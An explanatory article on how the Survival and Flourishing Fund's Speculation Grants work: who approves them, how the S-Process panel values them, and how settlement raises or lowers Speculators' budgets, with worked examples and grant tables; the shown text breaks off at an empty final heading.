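# Survival and Flourishing Fund Speculation Grants: how speculators receive, spend and regain their budgets

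## The fund, its evaluation rounds and the choice of speculators

A Speculation Grant is an early charitable grant that one appointed person, a Speculator, approves through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF organises grant recommendations, mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype and now funds work on the dangers of artificial intelligence and on humanity's long-term prospects. Organisations ordinarily seek a grant by applying to a round, in which a panel spends months comparing the applicants. A Speculator can act much faster, in principle within a week of the request, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (February 2025). The panel later evaluates the same organisation, and the Speculator's budget for further grants rises or falls with the panel's opinion.

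Applicants wait a long time for money, because a round takes six to eight months and payment comes after that. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's timetable for 2026, applications to the main round closed on 22 April, recommendations were due in September, and payment would follow by the end of the year. An organisation that applied on the last day could therefore wait eight months to be paid. Rounds have also become less frequent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* list two general rounds a year from 2020 to 2023 but only one in 2024, alongside a small round for a single kind of AI hardware. There was again one general round in 2025. An applicant who just misses a deadline now waits most of a year for the next one.

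Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the web forum LessWrong and helped build SFF's software, discussed this schedule with the grantmaker Austin Chen in 2026. According to Chen's account, *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka thought one round a year was "less bad than it sounds" because Speculators give out a fair amount of money between rounds. He still found the annual process slow and heavy, and wanted to run a rival process every quarter.

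SFF publishes grant recommendations, and other entities send all the money. Most Speculation Grants go through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor proposes gifts. Some, including grants to companies, go through Survival and Flourishing Corp, a public benefit corporation whose main client is Tallinn. SFF calls Tallinn the Funder, meaning the donor whose money a round allocates. All the money in the Speculation Grants program has so far been Tallinn's, though other Funders may join later.

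### How a round turns opinions into sums of money

SFF calls its procedure the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". SFF and the round's Funders together choose the panel members, called Recommenders, who change from round to round. For each application, a Recommender draws a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given how much money the organisation already has. The software lets the curve stay level or fall, but never rise. This suits most charities well enough, since they tend to spend their first money on what matters most to them. But it is a poor fit for a project that needs, say, $200,000 before it can do anything, because the true curve would start near zero and then jump.

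For example, suppose a Funder has $90,000 to divide between two invented charities, Alder and Birch. A single Recommender values Alder's first dollar at 1.0, with the value of each further dollar falling in a straight line to zero at $100,000. Birch's first dollar is worth 0.5, and its line reaches zero at $50,000. The simulator allocates the money in small steps, each time to the charity whose next dollar is worth more. Alder gets all of the first $50,000, because its next dollar is worth more than 0.5 until then. After that the two lines fall at the same rate, so the remaining $40,000 is split evenly. Alder ends with $70,000 and Birch with $20,000, and one more dollar to either would be worth 0.3.

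Suppose there is also a second Recommender, who thinks Alder is useless and gives Birch the curve that the first gave Alder. If the Funder trusts both equally, each directs $45,000, the first to Alder and the second to Birch. If the Funder trusts the first Recommender twice as much, Alder gets $60,000 and Birch gets $30,000. The second Recommender's low opinion of Alder doesn't block its grant in either case. Money counts towards a charity's total regardless of who directed it, so a Recommender whose favourite has already received plenty from someone else directs money to their next choice instead.

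In the real process the Funder also uses curves to express trust, with one for each Recommender showing how much the Funder values the next dollar that person allocates. Habryka stressed to Chen that the Funder moves last. By then the Recommenders have recorded their preferences for a wide range of budgets, so the Funder can see which grants another million dollars would produce before deciding whether to give it. Moving last also helps the Funder counter gaming. A Recommender might rank a good organisation low in the hope that a colleague will pay for it, leaving more money for the Recommender's own favourites. A Funder who reads the reasoning can notice this and shift money away from that Recommender.

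The 2025 round showed how much depends on the Funder's trust. It had twelve Recommenders: six on the main track, three on a freedom track and three on a fairness track. SFF had estimated $2 million to $4 million for each of the two smaller tracks. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the freedom Recommenders directed $13.99 million and the fairness Recommenders $1.8 million. A further $3.58 million was allocated using a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated panel member whose curves average everyone else's. Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts by hand.

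SFF says the system favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that everybody mildly likes. AI Safety Camp, a research training program, got a recommendation of $200,000 in 2025, all of it from the freedom track. The figure was zero in the main track, the fairness track and the simulated average. This matters to Speculators because the panel's curves later decide what their own grants were worth. A Speculator does not need to please the typical Recommender, since one enthusiast with enough of the Funder's trust can be enough.

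Because the curves extend beyond the money available, SFF can also rerun a finished round with a larger budget. It did so for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which shows where an extra $5 million or $15 million would have gone. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, would have received $780,000 of the extra $5 million or $950,000 of the extra $15 million. For METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, the amounts were $220,000 and $1.21 million. The two runs differ slightly because SFF had to extrapolate Tallinn's trust in each Recommender for the last $10 million. Nobody had to act on these recommendations, but they show that the curves contain more than a ranking.

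### Who becomes a Speculator

For 2026, SFF stated that Tallinn or an SFF Advisor chooses the Speculators, and it gave no criteria beyond the phrase "trusted individuals". *Initiative Committee*, an SFF document about a separate channel for Tallinn's giving, names two Advisors, Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad. Critch, an AI researcher, designed the process and software for Speculation Grants with Habryka, and both are Speculators.

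The program began in 2022. That January, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that Tallinn had invited him to take part, "along with a bunch of other nerds". SFF called this first group Speculation Grantors and described them as volunteers. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* states that individuals select these grants, not a committee that speaks for the fund, and that the grants may or may not match SFF's long-term vision. The 2026 rules are somewhat more demanding, as a Speculator should balance SFF's mission and Tallinn's philanthropic priorities against a personal view of what makes a strong request.

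The same general pool of Speculators handles every request, and each Speculator marks which round an approved application should enter. This mattered little while SFF ran one kind of round, but in 2026 it added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. SFF promised Recommenders with relevant expertise for those rounds, but made no such promise about Speculators. Nearly all the Speculators whose names are public work on AI or write about it. Since a Speculation Grant also guarantees an applicant a place in a round, the first person to read a climate project's application may well be someone who works mainly on AI.

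In February 2025 the list named 18 of about 40 speculators. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI researchers David Krueger, Steve Omohundro and Roman Yampolskiy, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Six of the 18 gave an email address. Aaronson, who had advertised his budget three years earlier, is not on the list, and SFF does not say whether he has left or did not ask to appear.

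The other Speculators, more than half, are anonymous. SFF allows this and appears to have published no reason for it. The motive may be that a person known to control several hundred thousand dollars will hear from many applicants and may find it awkward to refuse friends. Recommenders can also stay anonymous, though they do so less often (three of the twelve did in 2025), and SFF asks people not to work out who the anonymous ones are from the documents that others share.

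Anonymity makes the program harder to check from outside. SFF's table for 2025 gives the size of each Speculation Grant beside the organisation's name, but not the Speculator who approved it. The people whose grants await judgement also overlap with the people who judge. Five of the nine Recommenders who let SFF name them in 2025 (Soares, Mowshowitz, Bálint Gyevnár, Irene Solaiman and Nell Watson) were on the public list of Speculators that February. SFF's rules exclude a Recommender's own opinions when the simulator values that person's Speculation Grants, but the rules, as far as SFF has described them, do not address the opinions that colleagues on a panel hold of each other.

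### What the budget is and how it has grown

A Speculator never receives any money, so Aaronson's statement to his readers that Tallinn was "giving me $200,000 to distribute" is a fair description but not literally true. SFF describes the budget as "just an entry in a spreadsheet", which does not really belong to the Speculator and records how far SFF plans to follow that person's suggestions. When a Speculator approves a $50,000 grant, SFF lowers the entry by $50,000 and arranges for the money to go from Tallinn's donations to the applicant. The suggestion is not binding, and SFF reserves the right to change the whole arrangement if it notices problems.

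That reservation has had practical effects. Habryka told Chen that in 2026 SFF blocked Speculation Grants to all advocacy organisations, after about 25 organisations had been told to expect money under the existing process. He estimated that the delayed grants came to between $3 million and $10 million. Habryka is a critic with a competing platform, Lightcone Commons, and the sums are his guesses. Still, one should expect such episodes when a Speculator's budget consists of a promise to listen. The Speculators still had budgets in the spreadsheet, but SFF decided not to count them for a whole class of applicants.

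The Speculators' combined budget grew about fivefold between 2022 and February 2025. In 2022, about 20 people shared about $4 million, or $200,000 each on average, which is the sum Aaronson mentions. A later SFF announcement gave a total of about $10 million for roughly the same number of people, which put the average at about $500,000. That announcement dates from 2023 at the latest, because SFF still ran two rounds a year at the time. By February 2025, the total had doubled to about $20 million because SFF had appointed more Speculators, about 40 in all, while the average budget stayed the same.

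For February 2025, SFF gives a typical individual budget of $400,000 and an average of around $500,000. These could both be right if a few Speculators have much more than the rest, as one would expect when good grants increase a Speculator's budget and poor ones shrink it. This is an inference, because SFF has not published the individual amounts. SFF was still showing its February 2025 totals in June 2026, and no newer count of Speculators or of their combined budget seems to be public.

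The 2025 results give a rough idea of how much of the $20 million Speculators use. The categories in SFF's announcement add up to about $7.7 million in Speculation Grants to organisations that won a recommendation, more than a fifth of the $34.92 million that SFF associated with the round. The true figure is probably higher, because this sum leaves out any Speculation Grants to applicants for whom the panel then recommended nothing.

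## Approving a grant: timing, amounts and effect on the applicant

An organisation requests a Speculation Grant by filling in the SFF Funding Rolling Application, which also enters it for the next round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that "to get money faster, you have to provide more information, not less," because the panel will evaluate the full application even if the money has already gone out. Applicants can send the form at any time of year and change their answers later through a link in the confirmation email.

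Under the March 2026 rules of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), charities in most countries can apply, but companies normally have to be in the US, the UK, Canada or Australia. An independent researcher needs a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that agrees to receive the money on the researcher's behalf. SFF does not read proposals sent by email.

### From request to payment

Any Speculator can read a request, contact the applicant and approve a grant alone, though SFF expects Speculators to tell one another their decisions. SFF doesn't say why, but sharing decisions presumably stops two Speculators from unknowingly paying for the same thing and lets a second Speculator add to a grant that looks too small.

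Speculators have no deadline for answering a request, but most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month. SFF staff then arrange the payment. A charity typically has its money about 20 business days after approval, but checks by the donor-advised fund can add one to three months. Companies must pass background checks, which also take one to three months. A charity approved within a week could therefore have its money about five weeks after applying. One that waited a month for approval and then had the longest checks would wait about five months in total, which is still quicker than a full round.

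SFF does not ask grantees for a report after they receive the money, although the entity that paid the grant may ask for one. SFF generally does not follow what grantees do afterwards. The panel therefore values the grant some months later without a progress report to SFF, using the application and whatever its members know or can find out about the organisation.

### Approving early or waiting to see the field

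For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set an application deadline for each round and gave Speculators two more weeks to approve grants that would count for that round.

| Round in 2026 | Application deadline | Last day for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Main Round | 22 April | 6 May |
| Climate change | 10 June | 24 June |
| Animal welfare | 24 June | 8 July |
| Human self-enhancement | 8 July | 22 July |

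A Speculator who approved a request in January could get money to the applicant while it was most urgent, but could not know who else would apply by April. A Speculator who spends freely in winter may also have little budget left for a better application in spring. Waiting until 23 April allowed a Speculator to compare all the applicants and left two weeks to choose among them. SFF treats both early approval and waiting as normal. It advises applicants to submit early and says their chances are generally best while a round is open.

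If a Speculator approved a grant after 6 May, the applicant still got the money but was not considered until the following round. The adjustment to the Speculator's budget also moved to that round. If SFF continues to hold one general round a year, approving a grant one day late could delay the panel's decision by about a year.

After the last day for approval, SFF notifies the applicants whom no Speculator chose. Their requests stay open and a Speculator could still approve one, but SFF says the chance is small and that a new application after the round would be more visible. SFF gives no feedback to applicants who don't receive a recommendation, so they may never learn whether a Speculator disliked the project or ran out of budget.

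A Speculator can mark an application for a different round from the one the applicant chose. SFF gives the example of a Main Round applicant who seems to have a better chance in a theme round. Only the Recommenders for that theme would then review the application.

Applicants should check the dates with SFF itself. A listing on the grant-search site Granted AI gave 10 June as the deadline for the Freedom track and 24 June for the Fairness track. Both belonged to the Main Round and closed on 22 April, so anyone who relied on the listing for the Freedom track would have been seven weeks late. (The site does warn that the listing may be out of date.)

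### A guaranteed place in the round

A Speculation Grant gives an application a place in a round, which SFF calls guaranteed eligibility. SFF requires Recommenders to at least skim every such application, but they do not have to evaluate each one fully, because their time is limited. They may also evaluate applications without a Speculation Grant.

A Recommender can also whitelist an application, adding it to the round without a Speculation Grant. The applicant must have met that round's deadline, so Recommenders cannot whitelist late applications or ones left over from an earlier round. But they can invite organisations to apply, and could then whitelist those organisations' applications.

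SFF describes whitelisting as rare, yet applicants without Speculation Grants have sometimes received a good deal of money. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists 80 entries, nine of which show no Speculation Grant. Eight of those nine had support from the Fairness track, which was new that year, and they account for about $1.87 million of the $2.26 million that the track recommended. SFF does not explain how they entered the round, but the only ordinary routes it describes are a Speculation Grant and whitelisting. The Speculators seem to have passed over, or never seen, most of what the Fairness Recommenders wanted to fund, though this guess would be wrong if SFF made other exceptions.

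The pattern no longer held in 2025, when six of the 88 entries in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table lacked a Speculation Grant. All six had support from the Freedom track, and they received almost nothing from the Fairness track.

### What "over 95%" means

SFF states that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. Another Granted AI listing wrongly presents this as an approval rate, describing Speculation Grants as "awarded automatically to over 95% of applicants".

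Suppose 300 organisations apply, Speculators approve 100 of them, and Recommenders whitelist another four. If the panel evaluates those 104 applications, 96% of them have a Speculation Grant, although only a third of all applicants received one. The figure would still be 96% if Speculators had approved 100 of 1,000 applications, because applications that nobody approves mostly never reach the panel. SFF does not appear to publish the number of requests it receives, so the approval rate is unknown.

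Among applications that later received a recommendation, the share with a Speculation Grant was somewhat lower, at 93% in 2025 and 89% in 2024. A whitelisted application should still do better than average, because it already has a supporter on the panel.

### How the round counts the grant

A Speculation Grant is an advance on whatever the round later recommends. If an organisation has received Y dollars in Speculation Grants and the round recommends a total of Z dollars, SFF recommends a further payment of

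max(0, Z − Y)

which means Z minus Y, or zero if that would be negative. SFF calls the subtraction a grant deduction. The organisation ends up with whichever of Y and Z is larger.

In 2025, the Center for Humane Technology had a Speculation Grant of $50,000 and a recommendation of $468,000 from the round. The grant was deducted from the recommendation, which left $418,000 to pay. With the same recommendation but no Speculation Grant, it would still have received $468,000, but $50,000 of that would have come later. The Center for AI Safety had a Speculation Grant of $433,911 but a recommendation of only $289,000, so it received nothing more and could keep the $144,911 difference.

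SFF does not deduct such an excess from a later recommendation, so an applicant has no financial reason to turn down a Speculation Grant. However, SFF warns that a poor evaluation afterwards can hurt the reputation of both the applicant and the Speculator, though a good one can help both.

The remainder may come as a Matching Pledge, which SFF introduced in 2025 and which Tallinn pays only as the organisation raises money from other donors. In that year's round, SFF recommended $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, of which Speculators had already promised $60,000. The other $696,000 was entirely a Matching Pledge, paying 25 cents for each dollar from other donors. To collect the full amount, the Centre would have to raise about $2.8 million by 30 September 2026. Applicants chose whether to take part and at what rate, and those who did received a better evaluation in the S-Process.

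Some Speculation Grants also became conditional in this way. SFF's 2025 total included $0.88 million in Matching Pledges that it had previously awarded as Speculation Grants. Those organisations were no longer guaranteed a minimum unless they could find other donors.

The 2026 Main Round added a second Funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected the round to distribute $63.64 million, compared with an estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Under the rules of February 2025, SFF subtracts a Speculation Grant only from the amount it recommends that Tallinn give, because the grant came from his money. If that rule still held in 2026, a Speculation Grant would not reduce Moskovitz's share. For example, SFF lists $19,000 from Tallinn and $1 million from Moskovitz for an organisation called Dovetail. Under that rule, if Dovetail had already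 received a Speculation Grant of $50,000, Tallinn's $19,000 would have fallen to zero and Moskovitz's $1 million would have stayed the same, giving Dovetail $1.05 million in total.

### How large the grants are

SFF's running list for 2026 does not show Speculation Grants separately, so the grant sizes below come from its tables for 2025 and 2024. The counts are of entries rather than organisations, because a few organisations appear twice with different projects.

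| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries with a Speculation Grant | 82 of 88 | 71 of 80 |
| Total | $7.67 million | $4.83 million |
| Smallest | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Median | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Largest | $520,000 | $1.12 million |
| Grants larger than the later recommendation | 7 | 7 |
| Total excess over those recommendations | $0.59 million | $0.85 million |

SFF states no minimum, but the smallest observed grant is $10,000. In 2024, 21 entries had exactly that amount and 19 had $20,000, together more than half of the grants. Some of these sums were tiny for the organisations concerned. Longview Philanthropy, for example, had a Speculation Grant of $10,000 and then a recommendation of $522,000. The small grant can hardly have changed what Longview did that summer, and its main value was probably the guaranteed place in the round. Grants of these sizes were less common in 2025, when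 seven entries had $10,000 and eleven had $20,000.

Most of the money goes out in a few large grants. Fifteen grants of $200,000 or more made up 56% of the 2025 total, and six made up the same share in 2024. The tables do not show how many Speculators contributed to each amount. The largest grant, $1.12 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in 2024, was nearly three times a typical Speculator's budget, so it probably came from several Speculators.

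Large grants were also more likely to exceed what the panel later recommended. In 2025, five of the 15 grants of at least $200,000 did so, compared with two of the 67 smaller ones. This is partly because a larger advance is harder for a recommendation to match. A lower recommendation does not necessarily mean that the panel thought the organisation a poor choice. The Secure AI Project received the year's largest Speculation Grant, $520,000, and the panel still recommended $383,000 for it.

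The disagreement was much larger in 2024 for the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University, which had $480,000 in Speculation Grants but received a recommendation of $32,000 in the round. This difference accounts for over half of the year's $0.85 million excess.

The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received more in Speculation Grants than its recommendation in both years, with $260,000 against $53,000 in 2024 and $235,000 against $85,000 in 2025. SFF allows Speculators to back projects that they expect the panel to undervalue, at some risk to their budgets. The tables don't show whether one persistent Speculator did this or several people independently liked the institute.

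The 2024 and 2025 tables both omit organisations for which the panel recommended nothing. The seven excesses in each table add up to SFF's published total for that year, so the totals seem to omit those organisations too. A $100,000 Speculation Grant to an applicant that the panel then rejected would be the clearest sign that a Speculator and the panel disagreed, but neither the tables nor the totals would include it.

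## Settling a grant and refilling the budget

After the panel values a grant, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) adjusts the Speculator's budget in a step it calls settlement. SFF's description of settlement dates from February 2025 and covers only what SFF expects to happen by default.

### What SFF records when it makes a grant

In SFF's hypothetical example, a Speculator called Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute. SFF makes the grant, and her budget immediately falls to $150,000. SFF also records an impact future in Alice's name, an entry that it later converts into an addition to her budget. The size of the addition depends on the panel's opinion of the grant. SFF compares an impact future to a stock future, a contract whose value depends on a later share price, but describes no way for Alice to sell hers.

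The idea comes from impact markets, in which funders pay for charitable work after seeing how it turned out, and investors can buy a share of that payment in advance. According to *What happened to impact markets*, the proposals came from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Investors need not profit personally. In the scheme that *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024* describes, if someone puts $100 into a project that wins a prize worth twice its original valuation, they can give $200 to any charity but cannot withdraw it. Similarly, a Speculator's reward for a good choice is more money to give away.

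SFF sometimes calls its impact futures "certificates" and compares settlement to buying them back. *Speculation grants x hypercerts* proposes using actual certificates called hypercerts, which are digital certificates for a piece of charitable work. In the simplest version, SFF gives the Speculator a certificate for the decision to make the grant and later offers to buy it back at a price based on the panel's valuation. In other versions, the grantee issues the certificate, and it is unclear how large a share the Speculator should get and whether the Speculator could keep some of it. A spreadsheet entry avoids these questions because SFF settles all of it at once.

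### From the panel's curves to a new budget

To settle Alice's grant, SFF runs the S-Process simulator in an "evaluation mode". The simulator combines the Recommenders' marginal value functions and estimates what the first $50,000 of Tallinn's money for the Beta Institute was worth. The most valuable dollar Tallinn gives in the round counts as $1, which is the maximum. A grant's first-dollar value is the sum of the values of its dollars. If the Beta Institute's first $50,000 is worth 66 cents per dollar on average, Alice's grant has a first-dollar value of $33,000.

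The evaluation run leaves out other Funders. This could matter a lot for an organisation like Dovetail, which got nearly all of its 2026 recommendation from Moskovitz. If his $1 million were counted first, another dollar from Tallinn might look almost worthless. SFF also turns off a discount factor and a "hold funding" option, which in the real round presumably let Tallinn keep money for later.

SFF then adds up the first-dollar values of all the grants awaiting settlement. Tallinn chooses a settlement budget, the total that will go back to all the Speculators, and SFF divides it in proportion to first-dollar value:

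settlement normalizer = settlement budget ÷ summed first-dollar value

amount returned = first-dollar value of the grant × settlement normalizer

In SFF's example, Tallinn chooses a settlement budget of three times the summed first-dollar value, so the normalizer is 3. Alice's new budget is therefore

$200,000 − $50,000 + 3 × $33,000 = $249,000

Alice has recovered her $50,000 and gained another $49,000. A normalizer of 3 is generous, though. If all the grants were as good as hers, Tallinn would return $1.98 for every dollar the Speculators granted.

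Only the first $50,000 that the round recommends for the Beta Institute counts for Alice. With a normalizer of 3, Longview Philanthropy's $10,000 Speculation Grant in 2024 could have returned at most $30,000, even though the recommendation that followed was much larger.

### Three Speculators and one settlement budget

Suppose three Speculators, Bruno, Carla and Dinah, each have one grant to settle, and Tallinn chooses a settlement budget of $200,000. The first-dollar values add up to $82,500, so the normalizer is 200,000 ÷ 82,500, or about 2.42.

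| | Bruno | Carla | Dinah | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | $50,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $160,000 |
| First-dollar value | $33,000 | $40,000 | $9,500 | $82,500 |
| Value per dollar granted | $0.66 | $0.40 | $0.95 | $0.52 |
| Amount returned (rounded) | $80,000 | $97,000 | $23,000 | $200,000 |
| Change in budget (rounded) | +$30,000 | −$3,000 | +$13,000 | +$40,000 |

Carla gets the most back, but she is the only one whose budget shrinks, because her grant was larger than the amount she got back. The three budgets together grow by $40,000 because Tallinn returns $200,000 for grants of $160,000. If he returned only $160,000, the total would stay the same, and Bruno and Dinah would gain about $22,000 at Carla's expense. If he returned $120,000, the total would shrink by $40,000 and even Bruno would lose about $2,000, although the panel's opinion of his grant had not changed.

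Settlement therefore makes the program larger only when the settlement budget exceeds the total granted. To keep the Speculators' combined budget from shrinking in 2025, Tallinn would have had to return at least about $7.7 million. SFF does not appear to have published the settlement budget for that or any other round.

Tallinn can also add money outside settlement, so a Speculator with a large budget has not necessarily made good grants. After the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors, he doubled the Speculators' budgets, according to *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets FTX grantees*. One commenter there understood this as bringing forward money from the next round. Doubling the original $4 million gives $8 million, so the doubling may account for most of the rise to $10 million that SFF later announced.

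### Break-even, grant size and competition

SFF's formulas have some consequences that SFF does not spell out. A grant breaks even when the amount returned equals the amount granted, which happens when

first-dollar value ÷ size of grant = 1 ÷ settlement normalizer

With a normalizer of 2.42, a grant has to be worth about 41 cents per dollar to break even. Carla's was worth 40 cents, slightly too little. With the normalizer of 3 from SFF's example, the break-even value would have been about 33 cents, and she would have gained $20,000. If the normalizer were below 1, every grant would reduce its Speculator's budget, because no dollar can be worth more than $1. If Tallinn returns exactly what the Speculators granted, the break-even value is the average for all their grants, so a Speculator has to beat that average to gain. Speculators approve grants without knowing the normalizer, because Tallinn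 chooses the settlement budget afterwards.

A smaller grant to the same organisation returns at least as much per dollar as a larger one, because the simulator counts an organisation's first dollars and its value curve never rises. Take Alder again, the invented charity whose value per dollar falls steadily from $1 to zero at $100,000. If the normalizer stays at 2.42, a Speculator who funds Alder alone would get these results:

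| Grant to Alder | First-dollar value | Amount returned | Gain | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $9,500 | $23,000 | $13,000 | $2.30 |
| $50,000 | $37,500 | $91,000 | $41,000 | $1.82 |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | $121,000 | $21,000 | $1.21 |

The total gain is greatest at about $59,000, where the next dollar is worth 41 cents. But a Speculator with only $50,000 left would do better to split it among several organisations. Granting $10,000 to each of five organisations like Alder would return about $115,000, compared with $91,000 for granting it all to Alder. This may be one reason Speculators made so many grants of $10,000 or $20,000 in 2024, though a wish to get as many organisations as possible into the round would explain them equally well.

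Speculators also compete with one another if Tallinn sets the settlement budget as a fixed sum. If the panel had valued Bruno's grant at $45,000 instead of $33,000, the normalizer would fall to 2.12 and Bruno would get about $15,000 more. Carla would get $12,000 less and Dinah $3,000 less, even though the valuations of their grants had not changed.

In SFF's example, however, Tallinn sets the settlement budget at three times the summed first-dollar value. The normalizer then stays at 3 no matter how well Bruno does, and the extra money comes from Tallinn instead of Carla and Dinah. SFF's description allows either method.

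The two methods also differ when the panel finds an outstanding applicant that has no Speculation Grant. If that applicant's first dollar is twice as valuable as any other in the round, it becomes the new $1 reference and everyone else's first-dollar values halve. With a fixed settlement budget, the normalizer doubles and Speculators get the same amounts as before, whereas with a fixed multiple of 3 they get half as much.

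### Speculators who sit on the panel

If Alice is also a Recommender, SFF removes her values from the simulator when it calculates what her own grant is worth, which it calls recusal. Otherwise, she could increase her own budget by drawing a very favourable curve for the Beta Institute.

The 2024 panel overlapped with the Speculators about as much as the 2025 panel did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named six of its twelve Recommenders for 2024, and four of those six were on its public list of Speculators in February 2025: Deger Turan, Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and Irene Solaiman. Some of the four may have become Speculators after the 2024 round.

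Recusal can cost a Speculator much of her budget. Suppose Alice made a grant to the Beta Institute and is the only panel member who sees any value in it. Her curve could still win the institute a large recommendation, because SFF removes her values only when it settles her grant. The simulator would then use only the other members' curves, and Alice might get nothing back. If someone with the same opinions had taken her seat on the panel, she could have made a profit.

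The rule still leaves a Recommender with some financial interest, at least when the settlement budget is fixed. Suppose Bruno is on the panel and his low opinion of Carla's grantee reduces her first-dollar value from $40,000 to $30,000. The normalizer rises to 2.76, and the return on Bruno's grant rises from $80,000 to $91,000. Removing Bruno's opinion of his own grant would not prevent this. There is no public sign that a Recommender has deliberately marked down another speculator's grantee for this reason, and Tallinn can give less weight to a Recommender whose reasoning looks self-serving.

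### When the budget comes back

A Speculator has to wait for a round to end before regaining any budget. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's timetable for the 2026 Main Round, a grant made in early January could settle after about eight months. A grant made on 7 May, one day too late for that round, might not settle until September 2027 if the next general round keeps to the same calendar. That part of the Speculator's budget would then be unavailable for about sixteen months.

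The delay can also change who judges the grant, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund brings new Recommenders into each annual round. A grant that this year's panel would have strongly supported may be judged by people with quite different opinions.

Habryka told Chen that he expected his rival process to eventually move to something like monthly settlement. Speculators could then reuse the same money several times a year and learn much sooner what a panel thought of their choices.

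Speculators have also used their budgets outside SFF's rounds. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th* announced a separate round in 2023, funded mainly by Tallinn. SFF's Speculators could spend their balances on urgent requests from that round's applicants. The organisers planned to evaluate all these grants as part of the round and to raise or lower each Speculator's budget accordingly.

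### What the rules leave open

Tallinn can set the settlement budget himself or let the S-Process determine it. Either way, a Speculator's return is uncertain even when the panel's opinion is easy to predict. In the most general version described in *Speculation grants x hypercerts*, the fund first commits to a settlement process so that speculators know what to expect, but SFF makes no such commitment.

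The rules also don't cover how SFF values two Speculators' grants to the same organisation. Suppose Bruno and Carla each give Alder $50,000, with Bruno first. Applied literally, SFF's formula would value each grant at $37,500, as if each were Alder's first $50,000. The two grants would then be worth $75,000 in total, although Alder's first $100,000 is worth only $50,000. A Speculator could exploit this by splitting a large grant into several small ones, so SFF probably does something else. It might count the grants in order, which would give Carla a first-dollar value of $12,500, or divide the total equally, which would give her $25,000. With a normalizer of 2.42, her return would be about $91,000 on the literal reading, $30,000 if the order counted and $61,000 if they shared equally.

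Lightcone Infrastructure had an equal-sharing rule for a related problem. When four evaluators each directed $1,000 to the same organisation, each got $750 back to spend elsewhere. But that rule divided money during the round, and SFF has not said that it settles impact futures this way.

It is also unclear how a Speculation Grant is counted when it is larger than the later recommendation. SFF's formula counts the first dollars "recommended" for the organisation. If only the recommended dollars count, the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab's $480,000 in Speculation Grants in 2024 had a first-dollar value of at most $32,000, the amount of its recommendation. Even with a normalizer of 3, the Speculators behind those grants would have got back no more than $96,000 and lost at least $384,000. They would have lost less if the simulator also counted dollars beyond the recommendation,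 at the value the curves assign them. SFF may intend to count those dollars, since it switches off the option to hold funding, which could let the evaluation run allocate more money than the real round did.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also does not say whether the better evaluation that came with Matching Pledges in 2025 applies at settlement. If it does, a Speculator could gain because a grantee opted into a Matching Pledge on the application form.

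The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) caps the value of each dollar at $1 but mentions no lower limit. A commenter on SFF's forum announcement raised the possibility that first-dollar value can never be negative. If so, a grant the panel considered harmful would cost the Speculator no more than one it considered useless.

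## Judging whether the incentives work

Speculation Grants are meant to let a donor give money quickly while keeping a committee's scrutiny. A committee that checks every proposal makes applicants wait. If the donor instead gives a trusted friend a fixed budget, the friend can decide in an afternoon, but the donor may never learn whether the friend chose well. With Speculation Grants, Tallinn doesn't need to know in advance which Speculators have good judgement, because over several rounds the money should move towards those whose choices the panel values.

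The program gets money out early. By the time the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced its 2025 recommendations, organisations on its list had already received $6.74 million in Speculation Grants. The panel's recommendations covered about 92% of what Speculators had promised those organisations, though the list omits any that the panel rejected outright. Chen, who applied to SFF, called its application the most complicated he had ever seen but liked how quickly Speculation Grants arrive.

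### Predicting a panel

A Speculator's budget grows if the panel approves of a grant some months after it was made, whether or not the project eventually succeeds. A grant to a research group that impresses the panel and then achieves nothing helps the budget as much as a grant to one that makes a discovery three years later.

A developer of the S-Process has pointed out that Speculators also approve grants without knowing who will sit on the panel. This makes their task harder, but it pushes them to consider what well-informed people in general would find valuable, rather than cater to the tastes of particular panelists. Speculators can still guess some of the names, since Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, has taken part in four rounds.

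The panel is also short of time. According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Recommenders are supposed to spend about 30 hours on a round, and in 2026 they faced over 200 applications even after the Speculators had filtered them. That leaves each Recommender about nine minutes per application, or a panel of twelve under two hours in total. Mowshowitz has sometimes worked several times the expected hours and still felt "starved for time". A Speculator who has spent a day with an organisation's founders may well know more about it than the people who later value the grant.

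If SFF waited for real results, a Speculator's budget might be tied up for years. The panel's opinion is a quicker substitute, and a reasonable one if panels judge better on average than a single Speculator. SFF could now roughly check this by comparing the panel's valuations of the 2022 grants with what the funded organisations went on to do, but it does not seem to have published such a comparison.

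### Safe favourites

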